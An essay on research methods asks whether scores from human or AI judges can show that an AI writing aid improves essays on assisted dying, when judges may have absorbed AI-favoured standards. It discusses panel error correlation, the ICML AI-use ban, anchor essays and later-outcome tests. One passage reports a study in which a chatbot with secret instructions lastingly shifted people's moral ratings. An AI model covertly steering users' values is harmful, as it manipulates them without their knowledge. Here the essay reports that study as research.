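Nobody has run that experiment, so we don't know how far reviewers' standards have moved. But we can use the scoring model from the cross-judging trial to work out what would happen to both checks if those standards had moved almost all the way. In that model, s measures the features AI favours in a text, and g is the extra credit a judge gives for them. With a true gain of 0.2, unaided judges (g = 0) saw a gain of 0.2 and aided judges (g = 1.0) saw one of 1.2.

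### The same scores from a good aid and a bad one

Suppose instead that the unaided volunteers have talked to similar AI systems for years, which has given them a g of 0.9. They now see a gain of 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 points. The aided judges still see 1.2, so the interaction drops to 0.1, even though the aid and the texts haven't changed.

| Situation | True gain | g of unaided judges | g of aided judges | Gain unaided judges see | Gain aided judges see | Interaction |
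|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only aided judges have absorbed the standards | 0.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| All judges have absorbed them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| No judge has, and the aid is very good | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |
| All judges have, and the aid does harm | −0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The researchers observe only the last three columns. A mediocre aid gives gains of 1.1 and 1.2 if all the judges have absorbed its standards, and an excellent aid gives gains of 1.15 and 1.15 if none of them has. The trial has a standard error of about 0.16, so it would show no significant interaction about 90% of the time with the mediocre aid and 95% of the time with the excellent one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.06, so finding no significant interaction barely changes the odds between the two cases.

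The researchers would need about 8,000 judges for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.1. Even then, they would learn only that three months with the aid had moved its users slightly further than everyone else.

A null interaction can therefore mean that the aid improved the essays by standards people hold independently of AI, or by standards both groups of judges got from AI. In either case the essays improved "by standards both groups hold", but the scores don't show where the groups got those standards.

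The last row of the table is more worrying. Perhaps the aid taught volunteers to hedge even when their own arguments supported a firm conclusion, and this harmed the essays more than the aid's other lessons helped. The essays are half a point worse, but the judges reward the hedges so generously that they score the essays 0.4 or 0.5 higher. Twelve ethicists with a g of 0.9 would also see a gain of 0.4, with or without blinding, so a harmful aid would pass both checks.

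### When the unaided volunteers write like the AI too

The interaction also shrinks if the unaided group's essays contain the features AI favours. If the unaided volunteers had already picked up most of the AI's habits, their essays might have an s of 0.8 instead of 0. The aided essays would still have an s of 1, so the difference in s would be only 0.2. The interaction would then fall from 1.0 to 0.2 even if the unaided judges still had a g of 0. If those judges had a g of 0.9, it would fall to 0.02.

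In this case, the judges estimate the gain more accurately. They give extra credit to both sets of texts, so most of it cancels. Unaided judges with a g of 0.9 now see a gain of 0.38, down from 1.1, while the true gain is 0.2.

But the trial now measures only what three more months of AI add for people who already write somewhat like an AI. Suppose the features AI favours make an essay worse by half a point for each unit of s, and the aid has no other effect. The unaided essays have already lost 0.4 points and the aided ones 0.5, so a perfect judge would find a loss of only 0.1 points from the aid. Judges with a g of 0.9 would see a gain of 0.08 points.

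Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with causes that affect everyone. *Economic and social determinants of disease* (Marmot, 2001) points out that if everyone in a population had smoked the same amount, a study of that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Smoking would still cause the disease, but it would not explain why one person got it and another did not. Researchers would have to compare that population with one that smoked less to find the connection.

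### Why a bigger panel does not help

Recruiting more reviewers helps only with errors they make independently. Suppose each reviewer's error has variance v, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation r. The average of n reviewers' errors then has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m fully independent reviewers would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent reviewers who would do as well as the panel:

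effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, a panel of 100 reviewers counts as 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8, independent reviewers. The twelve ethicists count as 3.75. No panel, however large, can count as more than 1/r, which is 5.

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) considers twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Arbuzov writes that "the panel grows more confident and stays almost as biased as one member." Averaging the evaluators' judgements reduces their random errors, which change from one judgement to the next, to 0.29 of one person's. It barely reduces their biases, because the twelve are equivalent to only 1.1 independent evaluators in that respect.

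Even this formula understates AI's influence, because it covers only the biases on which panels differ. Arbuzov separately treats a bias common to every evaluator, which averaging does not reduce. Suppose the true gain is 0.2, ethicists everywhere have an average g of 0.9, and individuals typically differ from that average by 1 point. Ignoring other noise, a panel of twelve would put the gain between roughly 0.5 and 1.7 points, with 95% confidence. A panel of 1,200 would put it between 1.04 and 1.16. Both ranges exclude the true gain, and the larger panel's narrower range makes its wrong estimate look much more certain.

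Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured r for AI judges by having them choose the better of two responses when the right choice was known. Ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. More capable judges shared more of their errors. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4.

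*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for nine AI judges, which were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

A panel with a low effective number can still usually be right. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, and that of a mixed panel of eleven, whose effective number was 3.8, was right 91.5% of the time. But researchers who treat the votes as independent may overstate their evidence. When Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 questions from one category, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples. A test that allowed for several judges voting on the same question found a significant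 difference in 52%. The assisted dying researchers would make the same mistake if they treated the ethicists' 1,200 scores as 1,200 separate pieces of evidence.

The researchers also can't calculate r as Hossain and colleagues did, because essays on assisted dying have no trusted scores. If all twelve ethicists give an essay an 8, they may have recognised the same merit or made the same error, as with the law professors' agreement. The researchers can at least keep the ethicists in separate rooms so that they don't influence one another. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites evidence that people who see each other's predictions make more similar ones, which can leave the group less accurate. But separating the ethicists doesn't remove any influence from the years in which they all consulted the same AI.

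### Forbidding AI during the review

The researchers might try to make reviewers more independent by banning AI use until they have submitted their scores. Kim and colleagues' experiment at ICML is the best evidence of what such a ban does. Reviewers with and without the ban gave almost identical average scores to the 940 papers that both groups reviewed (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.067 to 0.071).

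The comparison between the groups could miss an influence of AI on reviewers' judgement, because many reviewers ignored the ban. As measured by the AI-text detector, the share of human-written reviews differed by only 12.8 percentage points between the groups. If that gap reflects AI use, the ban changed the behaviour of about 13 reviewers in every 100, and the other 87 would dilute any effect on scores.

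To undo the dilution, one divides the confidence interval by the gap in AI use. Dividing by 0.128 gives a range from −0.52 to 0.55, so using AI could have raised or lowered a reviewer's scores by half a point without the experiment detecting it. The answer depends heavily on which measure of AI use one believes:

| Comparison | Measure of AI use | Gap in use | Possible effect of using AI on a score |
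|---|---|---|---|
| Same 940 papers | Detector | 12.8 points | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Same 940 papers | Anonymous survey | 69 points | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| Papers moved at random to reviewers under the ban | Detector | 21.8 points | −0.11 to 0.23 |

The 69-point gap in what reviewers reported probably overstates the gap in the experiment. The survey included reviewers who had asked for the ban, and they seem to have obeyed it more. The detector classed 59.0% of their reviews as human-written, against 47.4% for reviewers who were willing to accept either rule. The survey was also voluntary and left out anyone the organisers had caught breaking the ban.

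The detector's gap has the opposite weakness. A reviewer who asks an AI to explain a paper and then writes the review herself has used AI, but her text may show no trace of it. And with 500 reviews per group, the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 19 points. If it is 7, an effect of a full point could have gone undetected. The true gap probably lies between the detector's figure and the survey's, so a very large effect is unlikely, but the effect could still be large enough to matter to the assisted dying trial.

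Dividing by the gap is valid only if chance decided who was under the ban, as it did here. The ban must also have affected scores only by changing AI use, which would be false if reviewers who resented the ban marked papers down. And it must not have led anyone to use AI who otherwise wouldn't have. Under such assumptions, the method of Imbens and Angrist (1994) gives the average effect of AI use among reviewers who use AI when it is allowed and stop when it is banned. The calculation does not cover reviewers who use AI regardless of the rule, and AI could influence them the most.

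How reviewers use the AI also matters. Even those allowed to use one were supposed to judge the papers themselves, but 36.5% of them reported at least one forbidden use. One reviewer admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". An average effect across all reviewers who used an AI, including those who only had it polish their sentences, could hide a larger effect among the few who asked it for a verdict.

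Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance alone can't explain their near-zero results, since the rules did change how much reviewers used AI. That is a fair defence of their finding about the rules, but it doesn't address standards that reviewers had absorbed earlier. If reviewers in both groups already had a g of 0.9 from AI, a ban lasting a few months would not have changed it, and their scores would still have matched.

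In medical trials, a control group can often start out untreated. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers trials of complex mental-health treatments, found that typically about one in eight people in the control group received the treatment anyway. At ICML, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI, nearly twice that rate. The usual remedies include keeping the two groups apart and having each clinician give only one treatment. These would help the assisted dying researchers during the three-month trial, but would not undo exposure from the years before it.

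Counting only current AI use can also mislead researchers who compare reviewers without assigning their use at random. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* (Erren, Lewis and Morfeld, 2020) illustrates this with a 1950 study of smoking and lung cancer. When all cigarettes were counted, the odds of lung cancer were 2.25 times as high for people who smoked more than 20 a day as for those who smoked fewer. Erren and colleagues then imagined that the study had counted only cigarettes smoked at work. If everyone smoked half their cigarettes there, the ratio rose to 2.44. If three-quarters of the cancer patients smoked only 40% of theirs at work, perhaps because they were already ill, the ratio fell to 0.59, which would make heavy smoking look protective.

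Similarly, an ethicist who has used AI for years may know its criteria so well that she no longer consults it, while a colleague who has just discovered it uses it every day. If reviewers were asked only about their AI use in the past month, the veteran would count as lightly exposed. If she favoured the AI-aided essays more than the newcomer did, exposure would seem to make reviewers favour them less.

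### When the judges are AI systems

A panel of only AI systems is the extreme case, because no one on it formed standards before using AI. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a panel with human experts. In the study, 148 teams of three invented products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. The teams spent 15 minutes generating ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes checking them. Researchers randomly assigned teams to have an AI assistant while generating ideas, while choosing them, throughout, or not at all. A fifth group had it while generating ideas, with a warning not to rely on it too much.

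Four people with experience in innovation management or industrial design scored the proposals without knowing which teams had used AI. They rated teams that had AI early 0.59 standard deviations higher than teams that had it late (p = 0.019). Their scores showed no clear difference between teams that had AI late and teams that had none. Early teams entered the second stage with about 20 ideas to choose from, compared with about four for the others. Late teams used the AI to look for new ideas when they should have been choosing, and submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI.

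Ten leading language models from five families scored the same proposals with the same rubric. They rated every group with AI at least 0.58 standard deviations above the teams without it, but their scores showed no advantage for early access (−0.08, p = 0.77). An organisation with only AI judges would have concluded that its teams benefited from AI regardless of when they got it.

The models looked like the better panel because their reliability was 0.91, compared with 0.44 for the human experts. Reliability measures how consistently a panel's average ranks the proposals. Huang and colleagues caution that the higher figure is not evidence that the models were right, especially since reliability rises with the number of judges. Scores from models in different families correlated at 0.67 on average, so adding a few more models would probably not have revealed the disagreement.

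The models did not simply favour their own prose. The teams had used a DeepSeek model, and removing both DeepSeek judges from the panel left the result unchanged. The models did penalise extra proposals less than the experts did, subtracting 0.06 points for each one compared with 0.18. This difference accounted for about a sixth of the disagreement over timing. Together with how much text came from the AI and how well the experts thought it was written, it accounted for about a third.

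The experiment does not prove that the experts were right, since they too may have had mistaken ideas about what makes a good product. It also does not show that people who use AI come to share these models' standards. But the researchers discovered the disagreement only because the two panels had different standards. If the experts had shared the models' standard for timing, the panels would have agreed, and the agreement would have looked like confirmation.

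### The objection that absorption is never complete

One could object that a g of 0.9 is far-fetched, because people differ in how much they use AI and how easily it influences them, and some will always resist it. As long as the unaided judges have a lower g than the aided ones, some interaction will remain for researchers to find.

That is true, but the check loses its power well before reviewers have fully absorbed the standards. In the table, the true gain stays at 0.2 and the aided judges' g stays at 1.0, while the unaided judges' g rises in steps.

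| Unaided judges' g | Gain they see | Interaction | Chance that the trial detects the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | Over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 10% |

When the unaided judges have moved halfway to the aided judges' standards, the trial will usually still detect the interaction, but researchers who trust the unaided judges' figure will overstate the gain by half a point. When the unaided judges have moved 70% of the way, the trial will miss the interaction more than half the time.

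A detectable interaction also shows only the difference in g between the two groups. An interaction of 0.3 could come from unaided judges with a g of 0 and aided judges with a g of 0.3, in which case the unaided judges are an excellent guide to the true gain. The unaided judges would be a poor guide if the values were 0.7 and 1.0, which would equally produce an interaction of 0.3.

Using another company's model doesn't obviously make a reviewer independent, although another version of the objection is that people who use different AI systems will absorb different standards. That would help if the systems made different mistakes, but in Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models from one company. Nobody has measured whether people who learn from different systems end up with similarly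 correlated errors.

The objection is strongest where reviewers have absorbed some standards and not others. Ethicists who have come to love hedges may still mark an essay down for an invented court case or a contradiction between two paragraphs. They would also notice severe harm. If an aid lowered quality by 2 points, judges with a g of 0.9 would see a loss of 1.1. A passed check therefore shows that the aid's damage, if any, is no greater than the extra credit reviewers give its style. Researchers need an upper limit on g to know how much damage could go unnoticed. If they could show that the ethicists' g was no higher than 0.6, an observed gain of 1.1 would mean a true gain of at least 0.5. They can't get that limit from the new essays, but they might get it from old works with known scores.

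## Where to find reviewers with less exposure

To find standards that AI has not shaped, the researchers could look at old scores. They could also recruit people who avoid AI, have given it up for a while, live where few people use it, or use a different system. These reviewers don't have to be free of AI's influence, but the closer their g is to 0, the more useful their scores are.

### People who avoid AI

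An ethicist who doesn't use chatbots won't have picked up habits from them directly, although she may still pick some up from her students and colleagues. But her reason for avoiding AI may affect her scores. If she thinks chatbots are ruining people's minds, she may mark down anything that resembles a chatbot's work. If an aid's true gain is 0.2 and her g is −0.5, she would see a loss of 0.3 and reject the aid even though it helps a little.

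Before a reviewer reads any essays, the researchers should therefore ask her why she avoids AI. If reviewers who object to AI see a much smaller gain than reviewers who simply haven't tried it, dislike is probably affecting the scores, and the second group's scores are the better guide.

People with less exposure to AI are also getting harder to recruit, at least in software. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes trying to repeat a study of how AI affects experienced programmers' speed. The programmers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

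The second study began that August, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. More programmers refused to take part than in the first study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

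In the new data, AI made the returning programmers 18% faster (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). METR calls these data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that AI would help most were missing. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

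The assisted dying trial could lose heavy AI users in the same way. If they refuse to enrol, the results apply only to people who can do without AI. If they enrol but leave when they learn they are in the unaided group, the two groups are no longer alike. Suppose 60 of the 200 unaided volunteers are heavy users with a g of 1.2 and the other 140 have a g of 0.7. The group's average g is 0.85, but it drops to 0.7 if the heavy users leave. The interaction then rises by 0.15, although nobody's standards have changed. The researchers would notice more people leaving the unaided group than the aided one, and could check how much the leavers had used AI before the trial.

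METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay. This approach should suit a panel of ethicists, who may be more willing to score without AI for a weekend than for three months.

### Keeping a control group away from AI

People who agree to go without AI don't always do so, as the ban at ICML showed. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, distinguishes contamination, in which members of the control group use AI themselves, from spillover, in which they are exposed to it through other people.

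Volunteers may also come across AI without looking for it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note that search engines now include AI and that many web pages contain AI-generated text. Some trials try to recreate older conditions by limiting the control group to "2023 level online resources", but McCaslin and colleagues note that the internet has changed since then. They also warn that participants may use AI "after hours".

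The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites, monitoring use and offering incentives to follow the rules. A bonus for staying off AI would be better than one for the best essay, which would give the unaided volunteers a reason to cheat.

They also suggest an amnesty at the end, when people can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. Excluding them could undo the benefit of random assignment, since the people who confess are probably heavier users than the rest. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a safer approach, in which the main analysis keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group and a second one estimates the effect among people who complied. The guidelines also warn that people in a control group may become discouraged,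 or work harder to prove they can match the others. Either reaction would change the unaided essays for reasons unrelated to what the aid taught.

The guidelines also recommend recording people's earlier AI use before assigning the groups, which would show what the volunteers brought with them.

### Giving up AI for a while

If few suitable reviewers avoid AI, the researchers could ask those who use it to stop. This widens the pool to nearly every ethicist, but even four days without AI can be hard. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to do without AI for four working days and keep a diary. They excluded one of the eleven participants for not following the rules. The other ten put off tasks, struggled with ordinary web searches and settled for worse writing. One, who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails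 to her professor, decided that they did not have to be perfect. An ethicist who lowered her standards in this way might score essays carelessly, and that would not make her judgment any more independent.

It is also unclear how long a reviewer would have to abstain. Opinions people pick up from a single conversation mostly fade. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that a five-minute chat made people warmer towards political opponents, but most of the effect was gone a week later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect on British adults' political opinions remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for five to ten months, and the AI's effect on their attitudes shrank from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

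Changes in views that are closer to a standard of judgement have lasted better, though over shorter periods. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were, on a nine-point scale, and then discuss them with a chatbot. For half the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the person's rating. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right afterwards and was 6.81 about two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. Ratings of the other acts, which the chatbot discussed neutrally, did not change significantly.

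The chatbot lowered high ratings and raised low ones, but extreme first answers also tend to move toward the middle by chance. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation, though the sample was small.

Another experiment measured intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, which is close to a preference for hedged claims. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found the same gain in humility 14 days after an AI-mediated conversation as immediately after it.

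*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) comes closest to testing abstinence from AI. In this experiment, 61 students did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. When the students who had used ChatGPT had to work without it, on day 7 and day 30, their creative performance fell back to its original level, but their ideas remained more alike. An ethicist who gives up AI might likewise lose its help in spotting objections but keep the standards for a good essay that they picked up from it.

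A reviewer who stops using AI may not recover her earlier ability. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that over four weeks, people who checked information with an AI's help became steadily less accurate on the items they then judged alone.

None of these studies measured how people score essays, or followed people who had used AI for years and then stopped. Researchers could test abstinence by having a large panel score some old essays, telling a random half to give up AI for three months, and then having everyone score the same essays again. Abstinence works if the abstainers reduce the extra credit they give for hedges and the others do not.

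They should report each group's change separately, because a change in either group can narrow the gap between them. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) re-examines an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which an AI talked people out of a misconception. Two months later, the correction's advantage over a neutral conversation had shrunk by 15.78 points. Only 6.01 of those points came from corrected people returning to the misconception, while 9.77 came from the comparison group, whose belief in it had weakened without any correction. Similarly, if ethicists who keep using AI continue to change, that could create or hide a difference between them and those who stopped.

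### Bans, outages and staggered access

A ban or an outage takes AI away from everyone at once, including people who would not give it up voluntarily. In spring 2023, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers there with others in Europe, using over 36,000 accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) found an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity among Italian users. It adds that some people may have got round the ban with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, so the estimate may include people who still had access to ChatGPT.

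Outages are shorter but harder to anticipate. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) used OpenAI's record of outages to study how ChatGPT affects learning. It counted the seconds of outage between a student's first and last attempt at a question. Students can't choose when ChatGPT fails, so outages create differences in use that don't depend on how able or keen a student is.

These studies measured code and grades, not what people consider good work. An outage, like the ICML ban, also doesn't remove the influence of years of earlier use. Even Italy's ban lasted only a month, and some people kept using the AI during it.

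Reviewers from places where people have never used AI much would be more useful, but they differ in other ways too. Ethicists from a country with little AI use may also have a different religion, a different law on assisted dying and different training. If they see a smaller gain than ethicists elsewhere, any of these could be the reason. A school ban may keep students off AI in class, but they can still use it at home, and the ban may not cover teachers, who would make better reviewers than the students.

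One expert told Paskov and colleagues that researchers make too little use of staggered launches, in which a company gives a new tool to some people before others. Suppose a university gives its philosophy lecturers an AI system in autumn and its law lecturers the same system in spring. Both groups score two sets of old essays, one with more hedges and lists of considerations than the other, before the autumn launch and again in winter. If the gap between the two sets' scores grows from 0.3 to 0.8 points among the philosophers and from 0.3 to 0.5 among the lawyers, access to the system may explain 0.3 of the philosophers' 0.5-point change. The other 0.2 would reflect whatever affected both groups.

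This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, so ideally the university should choose the order at random. It also fails if the lawyers already use chatbots of their own, which a survey or network records could reveal.

### Users of a different AI

If the volunteers' aid runs on one company's model, the researchers could recruit ethicists who use another's. Such ethicists are easy to find and don't have to give anything up. But models from different companies share many of their errors, as Hossain and colleagues found, and they also give similar answers to open-ended requests.

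Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. They gave each model 100 requests with no single right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 responses to each. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Responses from a single model to the same request usually scored above 0.8, so changing models added little variety. Most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

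Random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this only gives a sense of the scale. Two answers to the same request are bound to be more alike than answers to different ones. A better comparison would be metaphors about time written by 50 people, many of whom might also choose a river.

The models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may be more or less alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) points out that earlier work examined models at only a single moment, and aims to track them over time.

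AI systems that give similar answers may still teach their users different standards. Researchers could test this by having one group of volunteers use system A and another use system B, then asking both groups to score essays written with each system. If each group favours essays written with its own system, the systems have taught at least partly different standards, and each group can partly check the other. If neither does, the systems may have taught the same standards or none. Having both groups score old essays would help distinguish these cases, because if both had learned to like hedging, they would reward it there too.

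### Judgements made before the aid existed

To check whether essay markers' standards are changing over the years, examiners mix some old scripts with known marks, called anchor works, into the new pile without telling the markers which they are. If a script that once got a 6 now gets a 7, the markers have probably become more generous. An exam board would normally retrain the markers or adjust the marks, but the assisted dying researchers want to measure the change.

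Suppose a university has kept essays on assisted dying from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, with the scores judges gave them. Some people already listed considerations and hedged then, as AI does now. The researchers count these features in each old essay and use the counts to pick two sets that differ as much as the aided and unaided essays do. They then mix both sets into the ethicists' pile.

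| 2021 essays | Average score in 2021 | Average score today |
|---|---|---|
| Few AI-favoured features | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Many AI-favoured features | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The essays are the same as they were, so the extra 0.9 points must come from the judging. Today's judges have also become 0.2 points harsher on the plainer essays, but general harshness cancels out, as it did in cross-judging. If the same judges see a gain of 1.1 points in the aided essays, subtracting the drift of 0.9 leaves 0.2:

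corrected gain = gain seen today − (anchor gap today − anchor gap in 2021) = 1.1 − (1.0 − 0.1) = 0.2

The ethicists who score the new essays should also score the anchors. An ethicist who favors hedging will then see both a larger gain in the new essays and a larger gap in the old ones, so her taste cancels out when the gain is compared with the gap.

The correction assumes that hedges in the old essays appeal to judges in the same way as hedges in the new ones. A student's "I may be wrong about this" from 2021 might appeal less to today's judges than an AI's polished final paragraph, in which case the anchors would understate the drift. The researchers can repeat the comparison with several pairs of sets, each pair differing in one feature. As AI systems acquire new habits, the researchers may also find no old essays that share those habits.

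The comparison also works only if the judges in 2021 did the same job as the current ones. If they were lecturers marking first-year exams, they may have valued hedges less than professional ethicists did even then. The researchers should ask as many of the original judges as they can find to score the essays again. If the gap in these judges' scores has grown only from 0.1 to 0.4, most of the 0.9 probably reflects a difference between the two panels.

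Today's judges also read the old essays alongside AI-aided ones, which might make the old, plainer essays look worse than they did in 2021. Giving some judges only the old essays would show whether the mix affects their judgments.

A fourth difficulty is precision. Suppose each set contains 50 essays, each essay got three scores in 2021 and gets three more today, and noise typically moves a score by 2 points. The measured drift then has a standard error of about 0.33 points, so if it comes out at 0.9, the true drift could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5. Even if the uncorrected gain of 1.1 were exact, the corrected gain could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The researchers can't collect more scores from 2021, and even with unlimited new scores, the noise in the old ones would leave a margin of about 0.45 points either way, so they need a large archive.

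The correction works even if AI didn't cause the drift. Public debate about assisted dying since 2021 might have taught judges to value opposing considerations, and subtracting 0.9 would still convert today's scores to the older standard. To test whether AI caused the drift, the researchers can compare judges with different amounts of exposure. If judges who have hardly used AI drifted as much as the heaviest users, judges' own use of AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

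### Whether the old standard deserves trust

The corrected gain of 0.2 is the gain as judges in 2021 would have seen it, and they could have been wrong. They may have overlooked the argument about burdened patients. If today's judges learned from AI to appreciate that argument, part of the 0.9 is a real improvement that the correction removes.

The researchers can look for signs that the 2021 judges were competent, such as whether they marked down essays with factual errors or contradictions, and whether judges who worked separately gave similar scores. Judges who gave high marks to contradictory essays in 2021 would be a poor authority on the aided essays now. Essays with scores from 2009 would show whether the standard was already changing before chatbots existed, though a stable standard can still be a bad one.

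They can also ask today's judges for their reasons, starting with the old essays whose scores rose most. The 0.9 may be part improvement and part habit, and the anchors alone can't show how much is due to each.

### Criteria written down beforehand

Volunteers can also record their standards before anyone receives the aid. In January, each volunteer writes down what makes a position on assisted dying well reasoned and how many of the ten points each quality is worth. In April, someone else uses this list to score both of the volunteer's texts without knowing which came first. If the volunteer prefers her later text but it scores lower on her January list, her standards have probably changed.

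This takes little effort and doesn't require unexposed reviewers. *Principles and Guidelines* similarly advises researchers to fix their scoring criteria before collecting data, so that they can't redefine quality once they know the results. If they have to change a criterion partway through, they should report the results under both versions.

The method works less well for people than for research plans, because people can't state everything they value. A volunteer may write "considers the other side" and mean one serious objection, but in April take the same words to mean a balanced list. So someone else should apply her criteria. If two people using the same list give one text a 4 and an 8, the list is too vague to preserve her standard.

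The volunteers can make their lists more precise by also scoring four sample essays, some that commit to a view and some that hedge, as personal anchor works in January and again in April. If a volunteer gives a committed essay a 7 and a hedged one a 5 in January, then reverses the scores in April, her standards have changed even if she would write the same list again. Some people will reverse their scores by chance or because they have thought more about the subject, so the researchers should compare how often this happens in the aided and unaided groups.

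A January list can also unfairly leave out what the volunteer has learned since. If she had never heard the argument about burdened patients, she could not have given points for it. She should therefore be free to revise her criteria in April, as long as she explains each change and the researchers keep both versions.

Finally, a volunteer may have used a chatbot for years before January, or asked one to draft her list of criteria. The researchers can prevent the drafting by having volunteers write their lists by hand in a supervised room, but this doesn't remove the influence of earlier use. They can use the January criteria to see what changed during the trial, and essays from 2021 to see what had changed before it began.

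## Tests that depend less on reviewers' standards

Judgments from reviewers with less exposure to the AI still depend on somebody's idea of a good essay, and so do old scores. Researchers can rely less on that idea by waiting to see how a piece of work turns out, planting a known flaw in an essay to see who finds it, or setting the direction of an aid's bias themselves.

### Later results

In one case, AI-generated research ideas beat human ones in a blind review, then lost their lead when people tried them out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one project proposal each. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. An AI also rewrote every proposal in one style. In a small test, experts then told the AI's ideas from the human ones only half the time, no better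 than chance.

The 79 blind reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They also found the AI's ideas more exciting, but rated the two sets about equally overall. Their overall scores closely followed their scores for novelty and excitement, and were almost unrelated to whether they thought an idea was feasible. The reviewers also didn't agree much with each other. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, the halves agreed on which ideas were near the top and which near the bottom 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

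Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigning the two kinds at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 new reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
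|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, but none of those differences was statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The AI's ideas had lost their advantage, but it remains unclear whether the human ideas were better.

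Chance may explain part of the fall. The AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the AI's ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. Scores that are high partly by chance tend to drop when ideas are scored again, but that would account for only about half a point of a fall of nearly two points.

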